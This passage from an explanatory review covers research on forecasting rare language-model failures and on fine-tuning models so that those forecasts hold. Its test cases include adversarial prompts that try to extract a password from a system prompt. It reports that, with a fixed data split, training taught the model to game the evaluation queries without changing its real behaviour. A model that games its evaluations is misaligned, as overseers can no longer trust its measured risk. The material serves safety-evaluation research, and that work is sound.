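All these methods except Wu and Hilton's estimate how likely an output is for a given query. The 2025 forecasts concern how that probability varies between queries. This is why Pernice and Aranguri remark that the 2025 scaling law may reflect a dataset's prompts more than a model's outputs. They regard the two problems as complementary.

The remark is largely right. Each elicitation probability already accounts for the randomness of the outputs, so the line describes only how those probabilities are spread over the queries. If every query had the same probability, the worst of a million would be no riskier than the worst of ten. A less varied set of queries would also make the line steeper. In the worked example, the slope is −8 and the forecast for 100,000 queries is 0.021. If the one-in-1,000 query had the same risk but the scores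 in the tail were half as spread out, the slope would be −16 and the forecast would fall to 0.0056, even though the model is the same.

But the spread also depends on the model, which determines how likely each prompt is to elicit the output. Two models can have very different tails on the same queries, and safety training that blocks the most effective prompts would change the slope on the same dataset.

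Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, provide some evidence that both the model and the prompt distribution matter. They generated prompts from several artificial distributions and estimated how often models would write extremely long or repetitive answers. They ran the models at temperature 0, so all the randomness came from the prompts. The estimates varied substantially across models and across prompt distributions. They therefore treat the probability as a property of the model and the prompt distribution together, and they warn against reading their figures as failure rates in deployment. They did not fit Gumbel tails, so their results don't show how much of the slope comes from each.

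A developer could test whether the slope depends more on the model or on the source of the queries by fitting the line for several models on the same queries, then for one model on queries from several sources, and comparing how much the slope changes in each case.

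## Fine-tuning a model so that its failures can be forecast

If the slope of the tail depends partly on the model, a developer can change the slope by training the model. Schwarzer and Niekum propose keeping the forecasting method of Jones and colleagues at Anthropic and fine-tuning the model until its riskiest queries lie close to the line fitted to a small evaluation set.

Ordinary safety training doesn't necessarily have this effect. If it lowers every score by the same factor, the tail keeps its shape, and a rare group of queries that was far above the line before training will still be above it.

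### The forecast error as a training loss

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce a number called the loss. Schwarzer and Niekum use the squared error of the forecast as the loss. They split a large set of queries at random into m evaluation queries and n deployment queries, fit the line to the ten highest evaluation scores, and compare it with the highest deployment scores:

loss = Σ wⱼ [Q̂(n/j) − Yⱼ]².

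Here Yⱼ is the j-th highest deployment score, and Q̂(n/j) is the line's forecast for a deployment of n/j queries. The j-th highest of n scores is about as rare as the highest of n/j, so one deployment set can test the forecast at many sizes. The sum covers every deployment score that ranks as rarer than the highest evaluation score. With 44 evaluation queries and 891 deployment queries, these are the top 19 scores. The weights wⱼ make each factor of ten in deployment size count equally, which gives the highest score about 14% of the total weight and the tenth-highest about 3%.

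The slope and intercept of the line are simple functions of the ten evaluation scores, and each score depends smoothly on the model's weights. The training software can therefore calculate how a small change in any weight would affect the forecast error, which is part of the loss. Another term penalizes changes in the model's other behavior.

The loss penalizes overestimates as much as underestimates. The abstract of the paper's first version, *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, describes the method's usual bias toward overestimates as "safety-favorable". In the current version, Schwarzer and Niekum argue that this bias is not a reliable safety margin, because its size depends on the shape of the tail. A developer who wants a margin can add one to an accurate forecast.

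Schwarzer and Niekum randomly split the queries into new evaluation and deployment sets at every training step. When they kept one split throughout, the model learned to raise the scores of those particular evaluation queries without changing the scores of the deployment queries. The loss fell, but the error on new sets of queries was orders of magnitude higher. With new splits, a query can be in the evaluation set at one step and the deployment set at the next, so raising its score no longer helps on average.

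### Blocking updates that would raise a query's risk

Training can correct a forecast that is too low by making the dangerous deployment queries safer, or by making the evaluation queries riskier until the fitted line is steep enough to reach the dangerous ones. The loss alone doesn't favor the safer solution.

Schwarzer and Niekum therefore add an "improving-only mask", which drops a score's contribution to the update if reducing the loss would raise that score. Training then makes deployment queries that are riskier than forecast safer, without pushing less risky ones up to the line. For an evaluation query, the direction depends on how its score moves the line. When the forecast is too low, raising the highest evaluation score would reduce the loss, but the mask blocks that change. The mask does allow lowering the tenth-highest score, which also reduces the loss because it makes the line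 rise faster.

The mask does not guarantee that every query gets safer, because all queries share the model's weights and an update that lowers one query's score can raise another's.

Schwarzer and Niekum tested the mask in their password game, in which a model must not reveal a password given in its system prompt. The table shows the squared log error of the forecast and the probability, averaged on a log scale, that the riskiest held-out prompt extracts the password.

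| Training | Error before | Error after | Worst leak probability before | Worst leak probability after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No mask, one fixed split | 2.9 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.55 |
| Mask, one fixed split | 2.9 | 6.36 | 0.10 | 3 × 10⁻¹² |
| Mask, new split at every step | 3.08 | 0.070 | 0.07 | 3 × 10⁻⁴¹ |

Without the mask, the forecast became more accurate while the model became about five times more likely to leak the password on its worst prompt. With the mask and a fixed split, the model became much safer but harder to forecast. Only the full method improved both safety and forecast accuracy, but its runs were four times as long as the others, so the table doesn't show how much of the final accuracy came from splitting the queries again.

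### Results in the password game

The main experiment used Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, and 40 passwords. In each of ten runs, Schwarzer and Niekum trained the model on prompts for 33 passwords and tested it on different prompts for the other seven. They compared their method with supervised fine-tuning that directly lowers the leak probability on the same training prompts. They also tried calibration, which leaves the model unchanged and corrects its forecasts with a linear formula fitted on the training passwords.

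The method reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, while supervised fine-tuning, calibration and the two combined all gave factors below 6. The 60 is an average of each run's improvement, which a few runs with very small final errors can inflate; the median was 46. The root-mean-square error of the forecast fell from a factor of about 57 to 1.8.

An earlier version of the paper reported a factor of about 16 for supervised fine-tuning. Schwarzer and Niekum explain that they mistakenly used a different formula for the survival estimates in those forecasts. The correction makes their own method look better by comparison.

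They also measured how much training changed the model's responses to ordinary prompts. The Kullback–Leibler divergence in the table is zero if the trained and original models give every possible next token the same probability, and it grows as their probabilities move further apart.

| Measure | Forecast training | Supervised fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fall in the worst leak probability | About 40 orders of magnitude | About 40 orders of magnitude |
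| Divergence at the first generated token | 0.0064 | 0.95 |
| Divergence at the first token of a reply, thinking off | 1.35 | 2.44 |
| Normal replies to 16 ordinary prompts, thinking on | 14 to 16 | 0 to 9 |

Schwarzer and Niekum write in their introduction that their method changed the model over a hundred times less than supervised fine-tuning did. This holds for the first generated token, but the original model almost always uses that token to start its reasoning, so the measure mostly shows whether the fine-tuned model still does so. At the first token of the reply itself, where they also measured the risk, the difference was only a factor of about two. The replies are better evidence that the model still worked, although 16 prompts per run can reveal only severe damage.

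The improved forecast had little practical value here because the risk had become so small. The developer would care about the fall in risk, and supervised fine-tuning reduced the risk just as much, though it did more damage to ordinary replies.

### Larger models

In a first test, fine-tuning the eight-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 reduced the squared error by a factor of only 1.44 over three runs. This model leaked the password so readily that even small evaluation sets often contained near-certain leaks. The original forecasts were therefore already fairly accurate, which left less room for improvement. Training was also too short. Tripling the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, and training on eight passwords at a time instead of all 33 raised the factor to 34.

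Schwarzer and Niekum then made leaks rare again by giving the model stricter instructions, and generated new adversarial prompts against them.

| Model size (parameters) | Runs | Range of improvement factors | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 billion | 10 | 49 to 1,801 | 510 |
| 1.7 billion | 3 | 73 to 1,335 | 532 |
| 4 billion | 3 | 240 to 3,820 | 1,499 |
| 8 billion | 3 | 6 to 224 | 131 |

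The results for the largest model come from the saved version in each run that had the lowest error on the training passwords. The versions at the end of training had an average factor of about 30. With three runs and such wide ranges, the averages are too imprecise to show whether the method works better or worse on larger models.

These factors are also large partly because the original forecasts were so bad. The worst prompt in this version almost always worked before training, so always forecasting a probability of 1 would have given a squared error of 0.009 for the original four-billion-parameter model. The line's forecasts after training had a squared error of 0.113. A developer who already knew that such prompts existed could therefore have made a good forecast without changing the model. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, however, the constant forecast had a squared error of 195.6.

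### A gridworld with rare traps

In the other main experiment, a small neural network, rather than a language model, controls an agent that has ten moves to reach a goal on an eight-by-eight grid. The agent gains a point for reaching the goal, loses one for entering a trap and loses a small amount for each step. Each grid layout is one query, and its risk score is the agent's regret, which is the best possible total minus the agent's expected total. Most layouts have no traps, but about 0.15% have many. An evaluation set of 96 layouts usually contains none of these, while a deployment set of 1,920 averages about three.

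| Measure | Forecast training | Training for higher scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reduction in squared forecast error | 14 times | 15 times |
| The same, with calibration | 52 times | 26 times |
| Worst regret, as a share of its starting value | 1/3.5 | 1/2.6 |
| Gain in average score | 27% | 18% |

The results come from 30 runs of forecast training, which used the forecast error as the loss, and ten runs that trained the agent to score well on the same layouts. Calibration alone reduced the error by a factor of 6. Without calibration, the two kinds of training worked equally well for forecasting. Forecast training did better only after calibration, probably because its remaining errors were more consistent from one set of layouts to another, so a linear formula could remove more of them.

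Schwarzer and Niekum could calculate the regret exactly because the gridworld is simple. In a more realistic version, they estimated each layout's score from sampled attempts. With 16 attempts per layout, the agent's average score rose and the squared error fell by a factor of 29.7, compared with 10.4 for training the agent to score well. With one attempt, the error still fell by a factor of 6.5, but the average score dropped from 0.76 to 0.16.

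### Straightening the tail or shrinking it

A model's forecasts can improve without its tail becoming straighter, because every forecast error shrinks when the highest scores move closer together. To separate the two effects, Schwarzer and Niekum rescaled the trained models' scores to undo the shrinkage. In a separate set of runs with the stricter instructions, the mask had reduced the squared error by a factor of 185. After rescaling, the error was about five times larger than before training. By this measure, the whole gain came from shrinking the tail. Schwarzer and Niekum caution that other ways of correcting for shrinkage would give different values.

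Shrinking the tail makes the forecasts more accurate but greatly changes the model. For developers who want to keep the model close to the original, Schwarzer and Niekum replace the mask with a rule that lets a score return to its original value and penalizes any rise above it. They also penalize changes in the spread of the highest scores. This version reduced the squared error by a factor of 4.4 in the password game and 3.2 on the toxic prompts from WildChat. After rescaling, the factors were 3.5 and 3.2, so most of this gain came from a straighter tail.

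For the WildChat set whose worst prompt had a 3.2% chance of producing an offensive first word, that chance fell to 0.04%. Over 200 random splits of this set, the root-mean-square error fell from a factor of about 30 to a factor of about 4. But in each of the 40 held-out WildChat sets, the probability rose for at least one prompt, by up to a factor of ten.

An earlier attempt on WildChat shows why a developer should not rely on forecast error alone. All 12 runs made the forecasts more accurate, and the probability of an offensive first word on the worst prompt fell by 47 to 83 orders of magnitude. But the models had collapsed. On every ordinary prompt tested, they were almost certain to begin with a pair of asterisks, and the ones that Schwarzer and Niekum sampled gave no usable replies. Their failures on this measure were easy to forecast because they almost never began with any other word,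 offensive or not.

The penalty meant to preserve ordinary behavior had acted on the token that opens the model's reasoning, not on the first token of the reply. Supervised fine-tuning with the same penalty also collapsed the models. The later runs used the gentler method and applied the penalty to the reply, and the resulting models answered 79 of 80 ordinary prompts normally.

### Failures of a new kind

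A model trained to be predictable by one forecasting method might not be predictable by others. Schwarzer and Niekum checked this with five other methods, including fits to five or 20 points and one that estimates the tail's shape. In the password game with stricter instructions, training reduced these methods' squared errors by factors of 153 to 632 on the two model sizes they report. The model could also have learned to leak the password later in the reply, where the risk score doesn't measure it. The password never appeared in 8,064 sampled replies from the trained four-billion-parameter models. This rules out an average leak rate above roughly one in 2,700 on the tested prompts, but it can't confirm probabilities near 10⁻⁴⁰.

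Neither check involves a new kind of attack. The test passwords were new, but the training prompts included all the same families of attack, even the rare optimized ones. When Schwarzer and Niekum drew evaluation prompts only from the mildest family, training still reduced the squared error from 13.83 to 0.455, but they had split the training prompts the same way. They acknowledge that they tested only the kinds of query they had trained on.

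Training could worsen forecasts for kinds of attack it didn't include. In the earlier example of an unseen trick that works half the time, the forecast was 25 times too low. If training lowers the elicitation probabilities of ordinary queries to 10⁻⁴⁰ but doesn't affect the trick, the forecast would be almost 40 orders of magnitude too low. Training might instead teach the model a general refusal that also stops the trick. Testing on a family of attacks left out of training would show which happens, but Schwarzer and Niekum don't report such an experiment.

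The method also needs large training sets. It can directly lower the risk from a rare group of queries only if that group appears in the training set, so a developer worried about one query in a hundred million would need to score hundreds of millions of queries before training. With that many scores, the developer could measure the risk directly for any deployment of similar size. Schwarzer and Niekum expect their method to be most useful when a developer needs many forecasts from small evaluation sets. For example, a company that builds hundreds of applications on one model could train it on large query sets from some of them, then forecast each new application's risk from a few dozen queries.
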